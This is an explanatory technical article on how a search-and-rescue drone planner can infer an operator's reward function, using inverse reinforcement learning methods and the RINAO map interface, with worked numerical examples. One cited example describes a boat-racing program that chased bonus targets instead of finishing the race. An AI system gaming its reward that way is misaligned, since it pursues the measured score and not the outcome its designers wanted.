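# Inferring a planner's reward from sparse human input: inverse reinforcement learning and interface-based alternatives

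## What a planner must learn from a person, and two ways to learn it

An autonomous planner is a program that chooses a sequence of actions to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function defines that reward by giving each state or action a number for how desirable it is. A drone with the wrong reward function will carry out the wrong mission, however good its planner is. The person directing it usually knows what a good result looks like but can rarely write that knowledge down as a rule, and often has little time to try. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from examples of the desired behaviour. Interface-based reward inference uses what the person enters in a purpose-built interface, such as marked points, map sketches, priorities or sentences.

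*Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments* (Ray, Pandey and Ahmed, 2026) describes a search scenario based on Ray's experience as a volunteer rescuer in Boulder County, Colorado. A 23-year-old backpacker is overdue in the Indian Peaks Wilderness and may have been heading for Pawnee Peak. Since 9 October his car has been parked on the east side of Brainard Lake, an unusual starting point for that peak. Snow and high winds arrived the day before the search, so he may be sheltering somewhere shielded from the west. Two recent campsites have been reported, one in the northern valley and one in the southern. While another team covers the northern valley, the drone operator has orders to make a hasty search of the southern one, which means a rapid sweep along trails and other linear features.

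The operator learns all of this soon after reaching the command post and has minutes to pass it on. Records of earlier searches are little help because incidents differ too much for old data to show where to search now. The drone's software starts with a map of trails, streams, woods and buildings, but no information about which of them matter in this search.

### The planning problem

The scenario's search area, about 39 square kilometres, can be divided into some 3,900 square cells, each 100 metres wide. The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, such as the drone's cell and remaining battery. An *action* is a move to a neighbouring cell. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state.

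A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998, *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*). "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. So if a cell should give its reward only once, to keep the drone from circling over one good spot, the state must include a record of the cells already visited.

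Most planners also discount later rewards. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the value of a flight is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. At γ = 0.95, a reward collected twenty steps later counts for about 36 per cent of its undiscounted value. If the drone can reach only one of two cells, the one worth twice as much is the better target as long as reaching it takes no more than 13 extra steps at γ = 0.95, or three at γ = 0.8. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the discounted sum equals the expected undiscounted reward if the run has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step, which is a natural way to think about an aircraft that may have to turn back.

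The planner has to learn a reward because there are too many possible policies for the operator to tell the drone what to do in each state. *12.5 Decision Processes*, a textbook section on artint.info, gives the example of a grid with only 100 cells and four possible moves, which allows 4¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10⁶⁰. A reward function can consist of a handful of numbers, and it still applies when the drone takes off from a different trailhead.

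An MDP assumes that the planner knows the full state, but in a search nobody knows where the backpacker is. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds a set of observations and the probability of each one in each state. The planner works from a *belief state*, which assigns a probability to every possible state. Suppose the backpacker is equally likely to be in any of four side valleys, and a camera pass over the right valley has an 80 per cent chance of finding the backpacker. If a pass over one valley finds nobody, the probability for that valley drops from 25 to about 6 per cent, and the probability for each of the others rises to about 31 per cent. *Human-Centered Autonomy for UAS Target Search* (Ray, Laouar and colleagues, 2023) models a drone search as a POMDP with a hidden victim, unreliable sightings and a battery that runs down.

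The planner therefore has two unknowns, the victim's position and which places deserve attention. The camera provides evidence about the first, but only the operator can provide evidence about the second. In the 2023 system, the planner has its own reward for finding the victim, and the operator's preferences add an extra reward for each cell. Adding a term to an existing reward to guide behaviour is called *reward shaping*, and a theorem specifies which additions leave the best policy unchanged.

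### From a map cell to a number

Writing the reward by hand is easy when a win scores 1 and everything else scores 0, but it quickly gets hard for more complicated rewards. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, note that the designer has to foresee every obstacle, express each trade-off between goals in numbers, and then repeatedly test and fix the reward. They cite a boat-racing program that earned more reward for hitting special targets along the course than for finishing, so it pursued the targets.

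A common simplification is the linear reward. Each cell has *features*, measurable properties such as closeness to a trail, and each feature has a *weight* that determines how much it counts. The reward is the sum of weights times features:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

In the 2026 paper, Ray and colleagues calculate closeness as exp(−d/resolution), where d is the distance to the nearest trail, stream or other feature and resolution is the cell width. For an area the operator has sketched, they use the probability that a description such as "inside" fits the cell. The following cell uses those formulas with invented weights.

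| Feature | Measurement | Feature value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail | 50 m away | 0.61 | 2.0 | 1.21 |
| Stream | 100 m away | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| Road | 300 m away | 0.05 | −1.0 | −0.05 |
| Inside the southern valley | 90% probable | 0.90 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| **Reward of the cell** | | | | **2.88** |

If the cell were 300 metres from the trail and everything else stayed the same, its reward would fall to 1.77. Repeating the sum for every cell gives a *reward map*. The feature values come from geographic databases and the operator's sketches, so only the weights have to be inferred.

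The linear form can only assign weights to features on its list. The standing features in the 2026 system are roads, trails, structures, flow lines (streams and other water channels), water bodies and tree canopy. Shelter from a west wind is not on the list, although it may matter more than any of these features in this search, so the operator would have to sketch the sheltered slopes as a new area.

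### Every input as a choice

To get from an operator's input to weights, an algorithm needs a model of how people produce inputs. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose one that covers a wide range of them. A person who gives an input has chosen it from a set of options, and the choice is approximately the best one for the reward that the person has in mind. The *noisy choice model* makes "approximately" precise:

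P(choice c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)), summed over every option c′ in the set

Here r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If two flights have rewards of 3 and 2, the person chooses at random when β = 0, picks the better flight 73 per cent of the time when β = 1, and picks it more than 99 per cent of the time when β = 5. Doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β, so we cannot tell strong preferences from careful answers by the choices alone.

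Bayes' rule then turns the model around, from choices to weights:

P(weights | choice) ∝ P(choice | weights) × P(weights)

Suppose the operator cares mostly about trails (weight 2 on trails, 1 on streams) or mostly about streams (weight 1 on trails, 2 on streams), and the two are equally likely initially. The interface shows one flight along a trail and an equally long one along a stream, each scoring 1 on its own feature and 0 on the other. The operator picks the trail. With β = 1, the probability of the trail hypothesis rises from 50 to 73 per cent. A second, independent answer of the same kind raises it to 88 per cent, and a third to 95. The probabilities of different kinds of input also multiply if the inputs are independent of one another given the reward.

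Inputs differ in the set of options the person chooses from and the behaviour each option stands for. Jeon and colleagues specify both for paths, comparisons, hand-written rewards and sentences. They don't include map points, but the same interpretation extends to them.

| Input | Options | Behaviour that an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| A drawn flight path | Every path the operator could have drawn | The path itself |
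| An answer to a comparison query | The two paths on the screen | The path itself |
| A hand-written reward | Every reward the operator might have written | The flights that this reward produces in the training area |
| A sentence such as "stay off the lake" | Every instruction the operator might have given | Any flight that fits the sentence, all equally likely |
| A "visit here" point | "Visit" or "avoid" for that cell | Going to the cell, worth r, or leaving it out, worth 0 |

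Jeon and colleagues treat even a hand-written reward as evidence about the true reward, trustworthy only in the places where its author tried it out. If the training valley had no lake, many different lake weights would have produced the same flights there, so a planner should put little trust in the written lake weight elsewhere.

For points, Ray and colleagues set the probability of a "visit" label at exp(r)/(1 + exp(r)). They present this as a logistic function and not as a choice, but it is exactly what the noisy choice model gives for two options worth r and 0 with β = 1. The cell in the worked example, at 2.88, would get a "visit" label with a probability of about 95 per cent. This probability covers only which label a given cell receives. If the operator were instead modelled as choosing this cell out of 3,900, leaving a cell unmarked would be slight evidence that it is worth less.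 The 2026 model does not use unmarked cells this way, which seems wise because an operator might stop after six points only because the helicopter is leaving.

Large option sets make an input more informative, since a person who draws one path has implicitly rejected all the others. They are also easier to get wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because he never noticed the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes he saw both will infer that he likes flashy packets. The paper also simulates the problem in small grid worlds containing lava and a goal. In one experiment, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so demonstrated a long one that touched lava. The inference procedure assumed that this person had also considered and rejected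 a route that avoided lava altogether, and its estimate of the reward was badly wrong.

Most errors of this type did less harm. Across randomized trials of five kinds of mismatch, the median loss of reward was zero. The worst losses occurred when each set contained options missing from the other and only the robot thought the best option was available. A rescuer could easily create that situation by drawing a drone's route along a trail, as a walker would go, without thinking of the direct line over the ridge.

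### Two routes to the same weights

IRL and interface-based inference can both produce weights for the same features. They differ mainly in the input they require and the assumptions they rely on.

IRL requires demonstrations, in this case complete flight paths. It assumes the person demonstrates well, or at least that departures from the best path follow a known pattern. It also needs a model of how the drone moves, because the algorithm must compute which paths a candidate reward would favour. Ray and colleagues doubt that this approach suits rescue work, because operators may not draw paths that use the aircraft well, and because low-level route details are an inefficient way to convey what matters in the area.

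With an interface, operators can give inputs closer to how rescuers brief one another, such as "this valley", "that trail" or "keep away from there". RINAO, the interface in the 2026 paper, takes points, priorities and short structured statements about sketched areas. It still relies on assumptions, but these concern what the inputs mean, such as how far "near" extends or how much weight a "priority" deserves before any other evidence comes in. A designer has to fix these meanings in advance, and an operator with a different idea of "near" will get a different map from the one they intended. The two approaches also overlap, because a path drawn on a tablet is a demonstration given through an interface.

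A more basic objection to relying on demonstrations alone is that good teaching can differ from good performance. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) framed value alignment as a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. Because they share the reward, a robot that sees someone wants coffee should help that person get coffee, without wanting any itself. The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach the robot.

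Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, with θ anywhere between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items while the robot observes. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. An expert acting alone makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that takes this as expert behaviour can infer only that θ is above one half, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If both understand that making one of each means the two values are close, the human can do that, for a value of 1.00, and the robot responds with 50 of each, worth 50. The human's items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect people to depart from expert demonstrations in order to communicate better. An operator might well draw a detour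 over both campsites to show that both matter, and an algorithm that assumes an efficient flight would infer the wrong reward from it.

### How to compare the methods

The true reward exists only in the operator's head, so an inferred reward can't be checked against it directly. Comparisons between methods therefore use several partial measures: data needed, user effort, usability and value alignment.

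Data needed is the amount of input a method requires before it gives a useful result. Ray and colleagues measure this by counting map points, whether they stand alone or form a path. The count is objective, but it may not reflect the person's effort, since one sweep of a finger may produce fifty points in a few seconds while a single well-chosen point may take a minute's thought.

User effort has to be measured separately, as time spent and as workload. Workload is usually measured with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on how demanding people found a task. It covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Computing time determines how long the operator waits for a new map, but it does not measure how hard the operator worked to provide the input.

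Most studies measure usability with the System Usability Scale (SUS). People rate ten statements about a system from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and a fixed formula converts their answers into a score from 0 to 100, which is not a percentage. Answering 3 to every statement gives a score of 50, and the average across systems is about 68. A high score shows that people found the system easy to use, but the system may still have inferred the wrong reward.

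Here, value alignment means how closely the inferred reward and the resulting behaviour match what the person wants. Researchers can test the reward by asking people to rank the features that matter to them and comparing the ranking with the inferred weights. They can test the behaviour by asking people to judge flight paths. The two tests can disagree, because many reward functions are consistent with the same behaviour. For example, where a trail runs beside a stream, a planner with a reward only for the trail and one with a reward only for the stream will fly the same route. An operator shown that route would approve of both planners, and would notice the mistaken one only where the trail leaves the stream.

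## Inferring the reward from whole paths: inverse reinforcement learning

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) was the first study of IRL in machine learning. It characterizes the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and derives three IRL algorithms. Two of them require the person's entire policy, which no drone operator could supply.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an algorithm that needs only recorded paths. It has the more modest goal of finding a policy that does as well as the expert under the expert's reward function, and it can succeed without recovering that function. The algorithm is still a standard method, and Ray and colleagues chose it as the baseline for their trial with rescuers.

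### Counting features along a path

Abbeel and Ng assume a linear reward, so the only thing that matters about a path is how much of each feature it collects, and how early. The *discounted feature count* μ captures this. For each feature it adds up the feature's value at every step, multiplied by the discount for that step:

μ = f(s₀) + γf(s₁) + γ²f(s₂) + …

Suppose a drone can fly only two routes of three cells each, and every cell is either trail or stream. The trail route goes trail, trail, stream, and the stream route goes stream, stream, trail. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trail route has a trail count of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and a stream count of 0.81. The stream route has the same two counts swapped.

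The value of a path is the sum of its feature counts, each multiplied by its weight, so two paths with the same counts have the same value whatever the weights are. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, and the counts of two policies are within a distance ε of each other, their values differ by at most ε. An algorithm that matches the expert's counts will therefore match the expert's performance, even if it has the wrong weights. When chance affects the path, μ is the average of the feature counts over possible paths, and the algorithm estimates the expert's μ by averaging over the demonstrations.

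### The maximum-margin loop

To find a policy with the right counts, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm alternates between guessing weights and planning with them.

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature counts.
2. Guess the weights. Among all weight vectors of length 1 or less, take the one under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, t.
3. If t is no larger than the tolerance ε, stop.
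4. Plan with the guessed weights to get a new policy.
5. Compute the new policy's feature counts, add the policy to the list, and return to step 2.

Each round of planning shows where the latest guess is wrong. If the trail weight is too high, the new policy will spend more time on trails than the expert did, and the next guess has to correct for that. Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends within a number of rounds that grows slightly faster than the number of features.

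In the two-route example, suppose the operator demonstrates the trail route and the loop happens to start with the stream route. The widest margin, 1.54, comes from a weight of 0.71 on trails and −0.71 on streams. A planner with these weights chooses the trail route, as the operator did, so the counts match exactly and the loop stops. However, the weights penalize streams, and nothing in the demonstration shows that the operator dislikes them.

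The loop returns a list of policies, at least one of which performs within ε of the expert under the true weights. A designer can inspect them and pick one, or the algorithm can mix them by drawing one at random before each run, with probabilities that bring the average counts as close as possible to the expert's. A rescuer may find the mixture unsuitable even if its average counts match. Suppose all-trail and all-stream routes were also available. A drone that flew only trails on 70 per cent of its flights and only streams on the other 30 per cent would almost exactly match the counts of an operator who always flew the trail route, which includes both, without ever flying that route.

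### Two minutes of driving

Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on a simulated motorway. The car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and can drive in any of three lanes or off the road on either side. The 15 features record which of these five positions the car is in and the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. In the "nice" style he avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, and in the "nasty" style he hit as many cars as possible. The other styles were driving in the right lane but leaving the road to avoid cars, driving off the road on the right but returning to hit cars, and staying in the middle lane regardless of traffic.

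The algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each style, and the researchers then picked a policy by inspection. The table gives the weights that produced the chosen policies and some of the feature counts, scaled so that the five positions add up to about 1.

| Feature | Nice: driver | Nice: learned | Nice: weight | Nasty: driver | Nasty: learned | Nasty: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.077 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.234 |
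| Off road, left | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.044 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.110 |
| Left lane | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| Middle lane | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.008 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.049 |
| Right lane | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.032 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.058 |
| Off road, right | 0.07 | 0.08 | −0.004 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.006 |

Abbeel and Ng judged qualitatively that the learned policy reproduced the demonstrated style in all five cases. They could not score the policies against a true reward because nobody had specified one. The learned weights mostly make sense, although Abbeel and Ng stress that their theory does not guarantee this. In one exception, the driver held the middle lane and ignored other cars, yet the algorithm gave collisions a small positive weight.

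### How many demonstrations the theory requires

Abbeel and Ng also calculate how many demonstrations are enough. With k features, the learned policy performs within ε of the expert with a probability of at least 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

For a rescue drone we can take k = 6, the number of standing map features in the 2026 system, and γ = 0.95, the discount that Ray and colleagues gave their test planner. Abbeel and Ng limit the reward of a state to 1, so with this discount no flight can be worth more than 20. If we accept a loss of 1 and a 5 per cent risk of exceeding it, the formula gives about 26,300 demonstrations. If we accept a loss of 2, it still gives about 6,600.

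Two minutes of driving was enough in the simulation, so the formula clearly greatly overestimates the data needed in ordinary cases. This is because the proof has to cover the worst case, in which an expert's feature counts swing between 0 and 20 from one demonstration to the next. It also requires all six estimated counts to be accurate to about 0.2 at once, so that the result holds for every possible set of weights. Real experts are much more consistent. If the drone always starts from the same place, moves predictably and has an operator who always flies the same way, a single flight gives the exact counts.

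A long demonstration also contains many short ones. The simulator recorded the driver's position 1,200 times in two minutes, and in that time he had to respond to one slower car after another. A sketched flight from one trailhead may contain only two or three real decisions.

Abbeel and Ng's other experiment used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions with one feature each, and a discount of 0.99. The formula would require about 400,000 demonstrations to come within 5 per cent of the highest possible value with the same 5 per cent risk, but in the experiment a few were enough to approach the expert's performance. Methods that copied the expert's actions directly needed far more, or never reached that level. When the researchers specified in advance which regions had any reward, the algorithm needed even fewer demonstrations. This matters for rescue work because an operator can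 choose a short list of relevant features in seconds.

### One path, many rewards

All these results concern performance. Having few demonstrations is a much bigger problem if the reward itself matters, because the operator wants to see it on a map or because a planner will use it in another valley.

In the two-route example, the trail route is worth more than the stream route whenever the trail weight exceeds the stream weight. One demonstration of the trail route shows only this. The operator may care only about trails, with weights of (1, 0) for trail and stream, care about both almost equally (1, 0.9), or have no interest in trails and want to avoid streams (0, −1). Even weights of zero fit, because they make every route equally good.

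Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that matching feature counts leaves a further ambiguity. People rarely demonstrate perfectly, and when they do not, many different mixtures of policies match their counts. Abbeel and Ng give no principle for choosing among these. Ziebart and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy: of all the probability distributions over paths that match the demonstrated counts, take the one that spreads probability most evenly. It expresses no preference beyond those that the counts require. For a map where moves have predictable results, it has a simple form:

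P(path) = exp(w·f) / Z(w)

Here w is the vector of weights and f is the path's feature counts, which Ziebart and colleagues sum without discounting. The *normalizer*, Z(w), is the sum of exp(w·f) over every possible path. This formula is the noisy choice model with β = 1 and all paths as the options.

The algorithm fits the weights by repeatedly comparing the demonstrator's feature counts with the average counts that the current weights predict. It raises the weight of any feature the demonstrator collected more of than predicted and lowers the others. There are far too many paths to list, so it calculates the predicted counts by working backwards from the destination. For each place, it sums exp(w·f) over all the ways to continue. It uses these sums to calculate the probability of each move, then makes a forward pass to get the expected number of visits to each place.

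If the operator flies the trail route three times out of four, the best fit puts the trail weight 1.01 above the stream weight. The one flight in four that took the other route lets the method find the strength of the preference as well as its direction. A single demonstration cannot determine the strength, because a larger weight difference always makes that demonstration more probable. The estimate then grows without limit unless the fitting procedure constrains the weights, as the one used by Ziebart and colleagues does.

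They applied the method to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles and about 13,000 trips over 12 weeks. After removing trips that were too short, circular or noisy, they used a fifth of the rest, or roughly 1,850 trips, to learn 22 weights for road types, speeds, lanes and turns. They then predicted the route of each of the 7,403 remaining trips from its start and destination.

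| Method | Distance shared with the driver's route | Trips with at least 90% of the distance shared |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, nothing learned | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noisy choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-margin method in this comparison is a later relative of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Maximum entropy did best, and the differences are statistically significant, but training on 1,850 trips improved on the fastest route by only about six percentage points. The weights also describe the 25 drivers as a group. Taxi drivers produce this data in their normal work, whereas a rescuer would have to draw every path by hand.

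The method that models a choice at each junction performs nearly as well, but it can assign different probabilities to equally good routes. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share the first road before they split. This method gives the lone route a probability of 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each. Maximum entropy gives each route a third, because it compares whole paths.

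### Keeping every explanation that fits

Maximum entropy still produces a single set of weights. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a typical problem contains too little information to determine one answer, so they infer a probability for every possible reward function. They start with a *prior*, the probabilities before any demonstration, and update it using Bayes' rule. They assume that the probability of each observed action rises exponentially with the reward it leads to if the expert acts optimally from then on.

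The prior encodes outside knowledge about the reward. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior concentrated around zero for tasks in which most places are worth nothing, and one that favours very low and very high rewards for tasks with a goal. They also show that Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithm is a special case that gives the most probable reward function under one such prior, provided the expert's policy is optimal and completely known.

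To see what the update does in the two-route example, suppose the three sets of weights are equally likely at first and the operator chooses between the routes according to the noisy choice model with β = 1.

| Weights (trail, stream) | Value of trail route | Value of stream route | Chance of flying the trail route | Probability after one such flight | Probability after ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
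| (1, 0) | 1.90 | 0.81 | 75% | 37% | 49% |
| (1, 0.9) | 2.63 | 2.52 | 53% | 26% | 1% |
| (0, −1) | −0.81 | −1.90 | 75% | 37% | 49% |

A drone still has to fly one route while the reward is uncertain. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy that is best for the average reward function has the smallest expected loss. After ten flights the average weights are 0.51 for trails and −0.48 for streams, so the drone takes the trail route. With thousands of possible rewards nobody can calculate the average exactly, so their algorithm estimates it with a random walk through the space of reward functions that samples more probable ones more often. On simulated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the algorithm's estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, even though the simulated experts either had not fully learned their task or planned only a limited number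 of steps ahead.

### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Ten flights nearly rule out the weights (1, 0.9), but even ten thousand would support (1, 0) and (0, −1) equally. Every cell on the two routes is either trail or stream, so the two feature counts add up to 2.71 on each route. Adding the same number to both weights therefore changes the value of both routes by the same amount and doesn't affect the choice between them. The same is true of Abbeel and Ng's motorway, where the car is always in exactly one of five positions, so adding 1 to all five position weights would not change the best way to drive.

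The two sets of weights lead to different behavior once the drone has other options. Suppose it can also cross a meadow, which has neither feature and is worth 0. A drone with weights (1, 0) will treat a stream as no worse than the meadow, while one with weights (0, −1) will avoid the stream. If staying on the ground is also an option, a drone with weights (0, −1) has no reason to take off. So one flight in a place with a meadow, or one question about meadows, can distinguish the two sets of weights, even though no number of flights over the original routes would.

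Other ambiguities are harder to remove. An expert who always makes the best choice would make the same choices if we doubled all the weights, so that expert's demonstrations can't show the scale of the weights. They also can't show whether the person's reward includes the shaping terms that leave the best policy unchanged.

Whether this ambiguity does harm depends on how the planner uses the reward. It does not matter for imitation in the same surroundings, which is why Abbeel and Ng could leave it unresolved. It does matter if the planner adds the operator's reward to one of its own, as in the 2023 drone system. For example, a single demonstration is consistent with both the weights (1, 0) and the weights (1, 0.9). Suppose the planner's own reward favours the stream route by 0.5. Under (1, 0), the operator's preference for the trail route is worth 1.09, so the drone flies the trail route.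 Under (1, 0.9), that preference is worth only 0.11, so the drone flies the stream route.

### Demonstrating only the difficult parts

If one well-placed demonstration can be more useful than many repeats, the person should help choose where to demonstrate. In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pan and Shen (2018) propose that the person give one or two complete demonstrations and mark subgoals, which are states that practically every successful path must pass through, such as the door between two rooms. The learner then attempts each leg from one subgoal to the next. If it takes more than a set number of steps beyond the minimum (5 for easy tasks, 20 for hard ones), the person demonstrates only that leg. The method fits the reward by maximum entropy IRL, with a neural network in place of the linear formula. It also learns from the failed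 attempts by steering the reward away from the features collected in them.

Pan and Shen tested the method on three grids, the largest with 32 by 32 cells, and on a simulated parking task with about 5,000 states. They report that the method needed "only a fraction" of the demonstration data that ordinary maximum entropy IRL needed, but give no figure. The choice of subgoals mattered. Randomly placed subgoals worked on the smallest grid, where they often landed near the useful states, but failed on the 16 by 16 grid. On the largest grid, the learner initially took slightly more steps to finish the test task than one that received complete demonstrations after each failure, but it reached similar performance with less demonstration data.

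Some of the saving over ordinary IRL may be a matter of training time. All the methods trained for the same number of rounds, and Pan and Shen suggest that ordinary IRL did worse because its larger set of demonstrations needed more. The study also provides little evidence about human effort. A shortest-path algorithm generated the demonstrations, and people chose only the subgoals and the starting points for the tests. Nobody measured how long it took to choose good subgoals, or how tiring it would be to stand by and correct each failed leg.

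Subgoals also suit parking better than searching. A car has to reach a particular position before it can turn into the space, whereas a drone can enter a valley from almost any direction, and two good searches of the same valley may share no cells except the launch site. An operator could mark both campsites as places to visit, but those marks would be preferences about the search, which the reward has to express anyway.

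### When the model of the person is wrong

The methods so far all interpret a demonstration through assumptions about the demonstrator, and if those assumptions are false, the methods can go wrong even with plenty of data. One assumption is about what else the person could have done. Freedman and colleagues' simulated demonstrator, who overlooked a route around the lava, shows how inference can go wrong when this assumption is false. Leaving the alternatives out of the calculation is also a mistake, though a tempting one because computing the normalizer Z(w) takes a great deal of computation when there are endless possible paths.

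In the two-route example, the trail route is worth 1.90 under the weights (1, 0) and 2.63 under (1, 0.9). Without the normalizer, the likelihood of each set of weights is the exponential of that value, which is 6.7 for the first and 13.9 for the second. The demonstration supports the operator who cares only about trails, but this calculation favours the nearly indifferent one. Weights that make every path valuable always score well in it, because it leaves out the rejected paths, which those weights also make valuable.

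Hoegerman (2024), in *Inferring the Human's Objective for Human-Robot Interaction*, gives the example of a robot arm carrying a cup. If the robot ignores the normalizer and assumes a nearly perfect demonstrator, it always learns to carry the cup upright, even when the person wants the opposite. Of two common shortcuts, averaging over a sample of alternative paths is more accurate for an unreliable demonstrator, and using only the best alternative is more accurate for a nearly perfect one. Hoegerman proposes a more careful sampling method and tested it with 10 people who corrected a robot arm by hand in three tasks. The motions the arm learned with this method were closer to what they wanted than those from the simpler approaches.

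The inferred weights also depend on how reliable the person is assumed to be. If β = 1, the operator who flew the trail route three times out of four had a trail weight 1.01 above the stream weight. If this operator is more careful and β = 5, the same flights imply a difference of only 0.20. The preference for the trail route is then worth 0.22 instead of 1.10, too little to outweigh a planner's own reward of 0.5 for the stream route. The designer cannot determine β from these flights alone, so has to assume a value or measure it in some other way.

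The feature list can also be incomplete. Abbeel and Ng show that if part of the true reward lies outside the listed features, the learned policy's extra loss grows at most in proportion to the largest amount missing from any state. This guarantee is useful when the missing part is small, but it helps very little in a search where shelter from the wind is unlisted and matters more than the listed trails and streams.

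The noisy choice model also treats mistakes as random, with mistakes that lose more reward being less likely, but people's mistakes often follow a pattern. Suppose the operator's true weights are (1, 0.9), so that the two routes are almost equally good, but the operator always draws the trail route because the trail is printed clearly on the map and easy to trace with a finger. In the Bayesian calculation, the probability of the true weights starts at 33 per cent and falls to 26 per cent after one drawing and 1 per cent after ten. Collecting more paths from this operator would only make the planner assign more probability to the wrong weights.

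## Inferring the reward from a marked-up map: the RINAO interface

Ray and colleagues built RINAO (Responsive Interface for iNtuitive Aircraft Operation), a web application for tablets that gives operators several ways to describe a search without drawing a path. For example, an operator who cares almost equally about trails and streams, but always draws the trail because it is easier to trace, can pick both from a list. The 2023 system took similar inputs, but rescuers marked up a paper map and the researchers converted the marks into data afterwards, so the rescuers could not correct the result as they worked.

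### What the operator enters

The screen shows a topographic map with drawing tools and a sidebar. The operator can use any combination of the following inputs.

| Input | What the operator does | What the model does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Visit or avoid point | Places a blue or red marker | Treats it as evidence about the weights |
| Feature priority | Selects a map feature or a sketched area | Starts the matching weight at a high value |
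| Sketched area | Draws a polygon and names it | Nothing, until a statement refers to it |
| Statement | Chooses "Go" or "Don't go", a relation and a sketched area | Adds a new feature with its own weight |
| No-fly area | Draws a red polygon | Adds "Go outside" this area, as a priority |

The relations are the eight compass directions plus "inside", "near" and "outside". After sketching a field, for example, an operator can enter "Go west of the field". In the Indian Peaks search, the rescuer might sketch the southern valley, add "Go inside the southern valley", select trails as a priority and put a visit point on a trail junction near the campsite.

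The operator then presses a save button to run the inference. The software draws the reward map as transparent magenta circles, with larger circles for higher rewards, and the operator changes whatever looks wrong and saves again. Ray and colleagues left the uncertainty of each estimate off the display to limit the operator's workload.

A reward map can show mistakes that would not be visible from a single route. If the inference has wrongly attributed a trail's reward to the stream beside it, large circles will also appear along streams far from any trail. The operator can then correct the mistake before take-off by adding a point or selecting trails as a priority.

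The no-fly area raises the reward of every cell outside its polygon but does not forbid the planner from entering the polygon. If the reward on the far side is high enough, the planner could still cross the area unless a separate rule prevents it.

### From the map to features

The six standing map features depend only on the geography, so the software can calculate and store their values before any incident. The closeness formula, exp(−d/resolution), uses the cell width as its resolution, so the cell size also determines how far a trail's influence extends. A cell 300 metres from a trail has a trail value of 0.05 on a grid of 100-metre cells, but 0.22 on a grid of 200-metre cells. Operators can change the resolution in the sidebar, perhaps without realizing that a coarser grid also widens the area that counts as close to a trail.

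### From a sketch and a phrase to a feature

"West of the field" has no exact border, so RINAO gives each cell a probability that the phrase fits. It starts by dividing the map into the region inside the sketch and one region beyond each edge. A *softmax function* gives the probability that a cell at position x belongs to region i:

P(region i | x) = exp(aᵢ·x + bᵢ) / Σ exp(aⱼ·x + bⱼ), summed over every region j

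Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the parameters of region i and are unrelated to the reward weights. Normally an algorithm would learn them from many labelled examples, which no operator has time to provide. Ahmed (2018), in *Data-Free/Data-Sparse Softmax Parameter Estimation with Structured Class Geometries*, showed that the shape of the regions can be enough to determine them. Two neighbouring regions are equally probable along their shared boundary, so aᵢ·x + bᵢ = aⱼ·x + bⱼ there. Solving these equations together for all the boundaries gives the parameters without any training data.

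The equations fix the position of the boundaries but not how sharp they are. Doubling every parameter leaves the boundaries in place and makes the transition across them steeper. The following example uses cells on an east–west line through the middle of a square field 400 metres wide, with an invented steepness of 0.02 per metre.

| Position of the cell | Probability of the region beyond the western edge |
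|---|---|
| 50 m inside the western edge | 26% |
| On the western edge | 49% |
| 100 m west of the edge | 88% |
| 200 m west of the edge | 98% |

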